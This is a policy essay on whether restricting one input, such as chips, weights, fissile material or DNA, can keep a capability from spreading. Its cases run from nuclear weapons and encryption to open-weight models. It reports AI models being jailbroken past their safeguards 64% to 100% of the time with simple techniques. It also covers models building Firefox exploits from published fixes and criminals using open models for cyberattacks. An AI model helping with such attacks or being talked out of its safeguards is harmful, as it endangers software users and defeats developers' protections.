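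Companies could also test how well small experiments predict large ones. If the method that performs best in runs a thousandth of full size nearly always performs best at full scale, researchers could do most of their work on few chips, and raw compute would be the better measure of what they need. If the ranking often changes with scale, they need the large runs. Developers must already have many such comparisons.

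The most convincing evidence would come from randomized trials, which Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run. Laboratories already ration chips among teams, so they could randomize part of the ration and compare the teams' progress. But a small change in the ration would be nearly useless. Even if a team lost half its compute, its research effort would fall to 0.78 of the original at a σ of 2.58 and to 0.73 at a σ of 0.61, a difference that chance could easily hide. If it lost nine-tenths, the figures would be 0.56 and 0.26. The trial would also have to last for months, because a government planning an embargo needs to know how well teams do once they have had time to find ways of working with fewer chips.

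## When one input became free: weapons, aircraft, biology and encryption

Until somebody runs such trials, the next best evidence is historical. Several times since 1945, one input to a capability that governments wanted to restrict became nearly free while others stayed scarce. The capability should have spread quickly if the free input could substitute for the scarce ones, but only a little if the inputs were strong complements.

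### Nuclear weapons

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published much of the science behind the atomic bomb in the Smyth Report, a general account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The report described the physics and the effort to produce the material for the bomb, but left out the design of the weapon.

By the 1960s, outsiders could work out a design too. In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California hired a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. The Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might be next to try, ended in 1967 with a design that the laboratory judged credible, though nobody built it.

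Only five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by then. The main obstacle was fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money on producing it and only about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The plants were enormous, and the few governments that had them could refuse to share the technology or insist on inspections. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

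Fissile material may not have been the only scarce input. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis adds physicists, chemists, materials and electronics specialists, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the strongest case for skill in their 1995 study *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They told readers of The Independent that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected the design to be the simple part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

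MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could in effect be uninvented. If building a bomb depends on skills that people learn only by designing and testing bombs, those skills could die out once the work stopped.

The Soviet program seems to support them. The spy Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets detailed information about the American design, yet they needed four years of all-out effort to test a bomb, while the Manhattan Project had taken about three. But the Soviets also had to find uranium and build a reactor, which would have taken years however well they understood the design. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a lack of skill or a lack of material slowed them down.

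The control on fissile material weakened when the means of producing it spread as well. In the 1960s, engineers developed the gas centrifuge, a much more compact way to enrich uranium than the Manhattan Project's plants. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the centrifuge's history in 20 countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 of them acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources." According to Kemp, technology stopped being a serious constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. Ordinary countries had become much better at manufacturing by then, and the machines they needed had not changed.

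Some of the technology also leaked. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the enrichment company whose British, Dutch and German partners are described in Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. Khan took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, and from the late 1980s a network he directed sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya had bought a great deal but still had no working enrichment plant when it agreed to give up its weapons program in December 2003 and handed over its equipment. Countries that developed their own machines had to learn the skills along the way, a stage Libya had tried to skip by buying the technology.

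Kemp argues that although many countries could enrich uranium, few have bombs because most don't want them enough, so governments should pay more attention to why countries seek weapons. According to MIT News, Kemp also concludes that current nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programs. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, points to Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which are all developing nuclear energy in a dangerous region. Miller argues that the reasons are political, since a civilian program attracts inspectors and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that American nuclear experts have argued since 1945 about whether to restrict supply or reduce demand.

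Fissile material was therefore probably a real chokepoint for about 30 years. Since then, the small number of nuclear states has been weaker evidence that supply controls work than it looks.

### Military aircraft

The United States aims to keep its rivals from having comparable fighter aircraft, but the designs have become easier to get. Hackers have stolen large amounts of data from American defense contractors. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping hackers steal files on a military transport plane and several fighters.

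Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that such theft helps much less than people assume, because weapons have become far more complex. They compare China with Germany before the First World War. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, making every older battleship obsolete, and Germany launched a comparable ship two years later. China has had much more trouble copying American stealth fighters, even with modern communications and espionage.

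A modern fighter contains many systems that have to work together almost perfectly. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis give the example of an engine with a 0.1% chance of failure, which would be unacceptable in a single-engine plane. They also said Chinese industry lagged in engines and aerospace software. Making such parts takes experience that engineers do not put into the drawings. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

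One objection is that China has made a lot of progress in military technology. Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2014 credited the improvement in Chinese weapons to better manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it obtained by spying. In *The Chinese Defense Economy's Long March from Imitation to Innovation*, Cheung (2010) predicted that China would eventually join the top tier of military powers. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, warned that China might match American military technology, something the Soviet Union never did.

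Events since 2019 support the objectors. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22. Early J-20s used Russian engines, but by 2021 China was fitting its own. Outside analysts estimate that China has now built more J-20s than the 187 F-22s the US Air Force received. China unveiled a second stealth fighter, the J-35, in 2024.

This hurts the Gillis' argument less than it first seems to, because they were explaining why imitation is slow, and twelve years is much longer than Germany's two. The stolen files probably helped China, but only alongside an aircraft industry that took decades to build. A country without that industry would get very little from the same files, which is presumably why only the United States, China and Russia have put stealth fighters of their own design into service. Other countries with stealth fighters,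 such as Britain and Japan, fly the American F-35.

Nobody fully controlled the scarce input either. The United States and Europe have restricted arms sales to China since 1989, but Russia sold China engines while Chinese companies learned to make their own. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the coalition lacked a major supplier.

### Biology

The information needed to make a virus has been getting easier to get for more than 20 years. Researchers publish the genetic sequences of many viruses, and companies sell made-to-order DNA at a small fraction of its price in 2000. In 2002, scientists in New York State reported making poliovirus from its published sequence. But they were experienced virologists, and people have since disagreed about how much such experience matters.

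Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) argues that know-how matters a great deal. Living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to how people handle them, so a written procedure that works in one laboratory can fail in another. Ouagrham-Gormley found that even well-funded state programs often got poor results, and that their success depended heavily on keeping experienced teams together and managing them well.

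The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example. It had plenty of money and trained scientists, and the police left it alone for years, but its attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s harmed nobody as far as investigators could tell. The cult then turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. By contrast, anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist with decades of experience, had sent them alone.

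Both cases fit the view that skill was the limiting input, though they don't show which kind of skill. One of Aum's mistakes was using a strain of anthrax that was harmless to people. This was an error of knowledge and judgment rather than a lack of manual skill, and a good adviser could have corrected it. If much of what people call tacit knowledge is of this kind, AI could weaken the barrier considerably.

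Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) make this case in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. They write that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks or months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

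Too many people have basic skills for any government to withhold them, but their number does not settle whether those skills are enough, which Ouagrham-Gormley disputes. Governments have a better chance of restricting made-to-order DNA. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen their orders and customers, and the group has put its members' share of the market at about 80%. The remaining fifth or so is plenty for a buyer who needs only a small amount.

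### Novices in the laboratory

AI models now do very well on written tests of biology. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this ability helps beginners in the lab.

Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, which together resembled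 the process of making a harmless virus, one that cannot multiply on its own, from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The figures for single tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

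| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the core tasks, so AI gave no visible advantage there. But the AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and its members who grew cells successfully did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

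This is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but poor evidence against a moderate one. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it, because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which someone working in secret would have to do.

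Participants' results varied widely around the averages. If success on each core task had been independent of the others, about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have finished all three. The actual figures were several times higher, partly because the same people tended to do well throughout and partly because some tasks depended on earlier ones. For threshold denial, the few most capable novices matter more than the average one, and a trial of this size provides very little evidence about them.

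In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, which began with a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly. Many of those 56 had requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started the hands-on part with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

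Much of the failure therefore came from bad advice rather than poor hands-on skill. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well were likely to be better at the other steps too. Hands-on skill also remained a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

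Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect future trials to find a larger benefit. But they tested only the models' advice, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used those models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November by an American developer, describes a smaller planning study without lab work. Ten novices planned a virus reconstruction with Reflection's Beam model and ten with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but no group worked without AI, so the study could show only whether one model helped more than the other. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

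AI's benefit to novices is already much larger on purely digital work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan with AI as with the internet alone. The institute also said that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. This claim conflicts with the pessimistic reading of Hong and colleagues' trial, but it is hard to weigh without the details of those studies.

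*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, adds that people with some university biology training may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can spot wrong answers. This fits Kremer's model, and it suggests that trials of complete beginners may be testing the wrong group.

Even a large benefit in the laboratory would not raise the danger by the same amount. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and a motive.

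### Encryption

With encryption software, by contrast, nearly everybody had the inputs that were still needed after publication. Until 1996, the United States classed encryption software with guns, tanks and warplanes. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations* (Hecker, 1999) explains that the Clinton administration then moved it to the Commerce Department's rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. American companies could generally export only weak versions, because the government wanted to be able to read foreign messages.

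The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. For much of the 1990s, the usual limit for exported encryption was a 40-bit key. In 1995, a French student broke a 40-bit message from the Netscape web browser in eight days, using computers at the institutions where he worked and studied.

By then, anyone who wanted strong encryption could get it free. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. The rules allowed the export of printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a new version and rebuilt the program.

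Foreign companies also sold encryption, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them strong. The law firm Reed Smith (2000) described the American industry's complaint that the rules restricted even fairly weak encryption that foreign buyers could easily get elsewhere. The controls failed the replacement and coverage conditions for a chokepoint. Governments had nothing else to withhold, because the only other input was an ordinary computer. An open-weight model is also a file that anyone can copy, though a large one needs much more expensive hardware.

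The U.S. government loosened its encryption export controls in stages. From January 2000, companies could export any encryption product to businesses and individuals without a license, usually after a single technical review, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). They could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments. A further rule in October (Federal Register, 2000) ended the 30-day waiting period and the separate treatment of government customers for a group of friendly countries. Some requirements remained, including reviews and reporting, as did embargoes on a few countries.

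Technology was one reason the government loosened its export controls on encryption, but companies also lobbied hard and researchers sued on free-speech grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the courts split, depending mostly on whether a judge saw encryption code as expression or as a working tool. A more committed government might have kept the controls longer, but it could not have made them effective again.

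The controls did have an effect while they lasted. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and outside North America that was usually the weak version. Using PGP also took skill. In a 1999 study, *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, only a third of the 12 participants managed to sign and encrypt an email correctly in 90 minutes. The controls therefore left ordinary foreigners with poor protection, while a foreign intelligence service or a careful criminal could get around them. A control meant for threshold denial needs to stop those capable actors, even if it leaves ordinary users unaffected.

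The shortage of skill ended when programmers built strong encryption into browsers and messaging apps, where it works automatically. Software can completely replace this kind of skill because the whole task happens inside a computer, but it can replace much less of the skill needed for a task that someone has to finish by hand.

### Were these cases picked because they fit?

These cases were to some extent selected for being difficult. Historians and political scientists write about nuclear weapons and stealth fighters because governments tried to restrict them for decades, and governments mostly restrict things that are hard to get. Kemp's study is less open to this criticism than most, because it covers the centrifuge programs of 20 countries, including the ones that succeeded easily. Gilli and Gilli rely on two cases, and the newer one now partly contradicts their argument.

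Hindsight also makes it easy, after a capability has failed to spread, to pick out whatever was missing and call it the binding input. A fairer test is whether people could name that input beforehand, and their record is poor. Wigner thought designing the bomb would be easy. Kennedy feared that up to 25 countries would have it. The experts and forecasters whom Hong and colleagues cite expected 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it to finish the core tasks. All of them overestimated how far the available knowledge would take people. With encryption, American officials underestimated this and relied for years on a control that could restrict little.

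Free inputs have also sometimes done damage quickly. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Within a month, the WannaCry attack, which the US government blamed on North Korea, used one of them to disable more than 200,000 computers around the world. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organizations had not installed it. As with encryption, the attackers otherwise needed only ordinary computers and some programming skill.

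When one input becomes free, a capability seems to spread quickly if the remaining inputs are digital and common, and slowly if they include scarce materials, factories or experienced workers. Evidence against this would include a physical capability that spread to countries or groups with no relevant industry within a year or two of its design becoming free. Germany's battleships came close to that speed, but Germany already had the shipyards. A purely digital capability that stayed rare for many years after somebody published the working code would also count against it.

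A new laboratory trial could also overturn the biology case. If, say, 30% of novices using 2026 models completed the core tasks, while the share without AI stayed near 6%, hands-on skill would look like a much weaker barrier than it did in 2025.

A technology can also stay rare because few people want it. The shortage of fissile material explains why few countries had bombs in 1965, but Kemp's findings suggest it doesn't explain why so few have them now. Few groups have ever tried to make biological weapons, so the small number of successes doesn't show how hard it is. The durations in the last column are therefore rough, and nobody knows the end date for biology.

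| Case | What became free | What stayed scarce | Could anyone withhold it? | What happened | How long the scarcity lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | General physics from 1945, workable designs by the 1960s | Fissile material, then mostly the wish to have a bomb | Yes, until centrifuges spread | Five nuclear powers by 1967, nine today | About 30 years for the material |
| Stealth fighters | Stolen design data | Engines, software and manufacturing experience | Partly, since Russia sold engines to China | China caught up slowly; most countries never tried or are still trying | About 12 years to a first Chinese fighter, longer for its engine |
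| Biology | Genetic sequences, cheaper DNA, expert advice from AI | Laboratory skill and judgment | Skill hardly; DNA orders partly | AI gave novices little help at the bench in 2025 and much more on paper | More than 20 years so far, possibly weakening |
| Encryption | Strong, free software from 1991 | Ease of use, until programmers built it in | No | The United States dropped most of its controls in 2000 | A few years for ordinary users, almost none for determined ones |

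## When model weights became free

Since 2022, AI developers have several times run the same kind of experiment by publishing a model's weights. Each release immediately makes the result of the whole training effort free, while chips, scaffolding and skill cost as much as before. If people lacked only the weights, use of the model should grow rapidly within weeks, but if they also lacked something else, use should spread only as fast as they can get it.

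### From Stable Diffusion to Kimi K3

In August 2022 the British start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. OpenAI had shown a similar model, DALL-E 2, four months earlier but kept most people on a waiting list. The Stable Diffusion file took up about four gigabytes and ran on a gaming computer's graphics card, so millions of people already owned the hardware to make pictures and had been held back by the lack of weights. Volunteers wrote free programs for using the model within weeks, and OpenAI dropped its waiting list in September. Criminals adopted such models too. By October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had found thousands of AI-made sexual images of children, and it warned that offenders were running open models on their own computers.

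The leak of Meta's LLaMA language model in March 2023 had more mixed results. Within about ten days, a programmer had released free software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had trained that version to follow instructions for under $600. A few skilled people had solved the hardware and scaffolding problems for everybody else. But the small versions were far weaker than GPT-4, which came out the same month, and Meta's license barred commercial use. LLaMA spread quickly among hobbyists and researchers but hardly at all among businesses.

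DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was the first open model to come close to the best closed reasoning models. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, but the app used a model on DeepSeek's servers, so its users didn't need the weights. The full model was too big to run on a personal computer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But R1 was better at solving set problems than at acting as an agent. Its first version did not support tool calls, so a scaffold could do little with it.

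In 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in between. Cloutier and colleagues judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. By August, Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. The comparison favors Fireworks because its figure is later, but businesses had clearly started using open models seriously. Free scaffolds already existed, and customers who rent a model by the token need no chips of their own. Before these releases, the main obstacle to commercial use was the quality of the free models.

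### How far behind open models are

Keeping a model's weights secret protects a capability until somebody publishes an equally good model. Estimates of how long that takes range from three to ten months, partly because researchers measure it differently.

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. To measure the lag on a given day, its researchers take the best open model and find the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of statistical resamplings. If it had to have the higher score outright, the lag in early 2026 would be six months instead of four. For hacking skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch AI index, on which GLM-5.3 is the top open model.

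*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and almost seven months behind on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may stall through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The US government's AI testing center, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

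In mid-2026, analysts on an internet forum measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark and an open model doing the same. Across 17 benchmarks, the lag was nearly twice as long on tests with private questions as on public tests. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Testers also often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score.

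The simplest recent count is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures how many days an open model took to reach an earlier frontier score.

| Measured by | Tests | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
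| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Forum analysts | Public benchmarks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Forum analysts | Private benchmarks | Mid-2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka | Frontier scores | December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

These figures are best read as lower bounds on the leading developers' advantage, because they count from a closed model's release. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the company has had the capability for seven. Leading developers also sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI can't count these because it can score only models with enough public results. A smaller error in AISI's tests overstates the advantage, since its staff made no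 special effort to get the best out of the open models.

### Short lag, lasting lag

People who doubt that governments can protect a capability by guarding weights stress how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building whole attacks by itself. Z.ai released it four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI found something similar with later models. In July, AISI had warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the big jumps that closed ones made in spring. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open model has now done so. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five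 months after Mythos 5 came out.

Those months had some value, because organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But a government that wanted to keep the capability from spreading widely got less than half a year of delay.

Others find it more striking that open models have trailed since at least the start of 2023, although every developer can study every published model. Something other than weights must therefore still limit developers at the frontier, and the obvious candidate is training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or 11 times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold to 60-fold a year, a developer with an eleventh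 of the compute should be roughly 7 to 13 months behind.

The lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests fits that range well, but the 4-month lag on Epoch AI's index does not. Either public benchmarks overstate the ability of open models, or the developers of those models have benefited from something other than chips, such as training on the answers of closed models. One pair of models isn't enough to tell which.

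Compute explains only part of the lag between open and closed models, because companies also choose to withhold their best weights. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on Epoch AI's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150, but kept the weights private even though it had plenty of chips. If one leading company decided to publish the weights of its best model, the lag would drop to zero that day. Compute also doesn't explain Amazon's position. Amazon owns far more of it than Moonshot, yet its open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's count, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

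Both views can be right, since the first concerns threshold denial and the second rival denial. It is unclear what keeps the lag from closing. If the cause is limited compute, the lag should grow as American rules make it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips abroad, though the crackdown on distillation could have the same effect. The lag should also shrink for any open developer that gets a frontier-sized cluster and tries hard to catch up. If such a developer still trailed by six months or more, know-how or data would be the better explanation.

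The trend so far does not settle the question. The forum analysts found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since, as it would if the leaders were adding compute faster than everyone else. But AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026.

### What it costs to run the largest models

According to *Kimi K3*, the description Moonshot AI published with the weights, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. The file takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Vast.ai, which rents out chips, says in its guide *Kimi K3* that a single server can run the model, while Thunder Compute, another rental company, concludes that none can. The memory figures support Vast.ai, since eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have about 2.3 terabytes in total, which leaves room for the model's working data. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips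 for serving customers, because the chips have to exchange a great deal of data for every token.

An eight-chip server of this class costs very roughly half a million dollars, but renting is far cheaper for occasional use. At a plausible price of $5 per chip per hour, renting eight chips for a week costs about $6,700, which a criminal gang could afford. Renting 64 chips for a month costs about $230,000, which a medium-sized company could afford.

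Smaller open models need much less hardware. Alpha Insights relays a developer's report of running all of Kimi K2.5 at 24 tokens a second on two Apple desktop computers, which together cost around $19,000 at 2025 prices. That speed is comfortable for one person reading the answers but slow for an agent, which would need about twelve hours to write a million tokens. According to the summary of an August 2025 study in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

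Most users don't need their own hardware, since hosting companies sell open models by the token. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. Hardware is therefore a constraint mainly for people who want to run a top model privately or at large scale. A host can refuse a customer, but the customer can go to another host.

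### Attackers with open models

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) is the clearest test of what an attacker can do with free weights. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the published fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of compute each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Opus 4.6, a closed model released six months before GLM-5.3, had almost always failed to write a working Firefox attack, though the two tests differed. GLM-5.3's own safeguards are a weak obstacle, since Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques.

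Those were experiments, and evidence of real attacks took longer to appear. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on September 22 that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining a free attack framework with a cheap model. The framework was a scaffold that security testers had built for legitimate use, most often one named Artex. The model was either an open one or a closed one that attackers reached through illegal resellers.

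The finding shows that free weights are already good enough for ordinary crime, but not that a lack of weights had been holding attackers back. Without open models, some of the same attackers would have bought stolen access to closed ones from the resellers. The NCSC also didn't break down incidents by model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria mostly use closed AI to plan attacks.

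Scaffolding may have mattered more. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike says that many groups do well enough with older models such as DeepSeek's. Those weights had been free long before September. In one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. The framework and the model together replaced much of the skill the attacker would once have needed.

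The flaws were old, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but didn't let attackers do anything new. The argument, reported in Lawfare, that open models have released capabilities that can't be taken back is true of routine attacks on neglected systems. It was less true of finding new flaws when Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026. Independent testers found that model competitive with closed models on structured security tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

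October 2026 also brought a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. But a disclosure usually means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, and defenders have the best closed models as well as the open ones. Lambert therefore read reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working.

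Attackers' records sometimes show which model and framework they used, so investigators could use them to learn more about which input limits attackers. If attacks rose after each new framework but barely changed after each new open model, scaffolding would be the more likely chokepoint. If closing down the resellers pushed attackers to open models and attacks didn't drop, neither the resellers nor open models would be a chokepoint by itself.

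## When one input was cut off: wartime supplies, gas, rare earths and AI chips

The cut-off formula predicts that when inputs are complements, cutting one off does more harm than giving it away does good. Free weights show only the effect of giving an input away, so evidence about cutting one off has to come from blockades, bombing campaigns and embargoes. These have usually done less damage than their planners expected.

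### Ball bearings and oil

In 1943, American planners chose ball bearings as Germany's weak point. Engines and weapons needed them, and plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half the German supply. Some 200 bombers attacked on August 17, and in September those plants produced only 35% of their earlier output. A second raid in October did more damage but cost the Americans 62 of 228 planes, and they did not return for four months. After the war, American investigators went through the German records and found that the raids had no measurable effect on essential war production (*Strategic Bombing Surveys*).

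As long as the other plants kept working, Germany still had about two-thirds of its normal supply of bearings. Manufacturers also drew on large stocks and redesigned equipment to take other kinds of bearing. The bombs had wrecked buildings more than machine tools, so the industry could move its machines to scattered sites. Output had recovered by the autumn of 1944.

Mark Harrison explains in a column for VoxEU that much German equipment used ball bearings where plain ones would do. The economist Mancur Olson generalized from cases like this one in a 1963 book on British food supplies, concluding that no good is essential in itself, though some of its uses are. Before the Second World War, Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour. By 1942 its food imports had fallen to half the rate of the war's first months, yet Britons ate about as many calories as before. Olson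 therefore criticized planners who chose targets with models that assumed fixed proportions, meaning a σ of zero.

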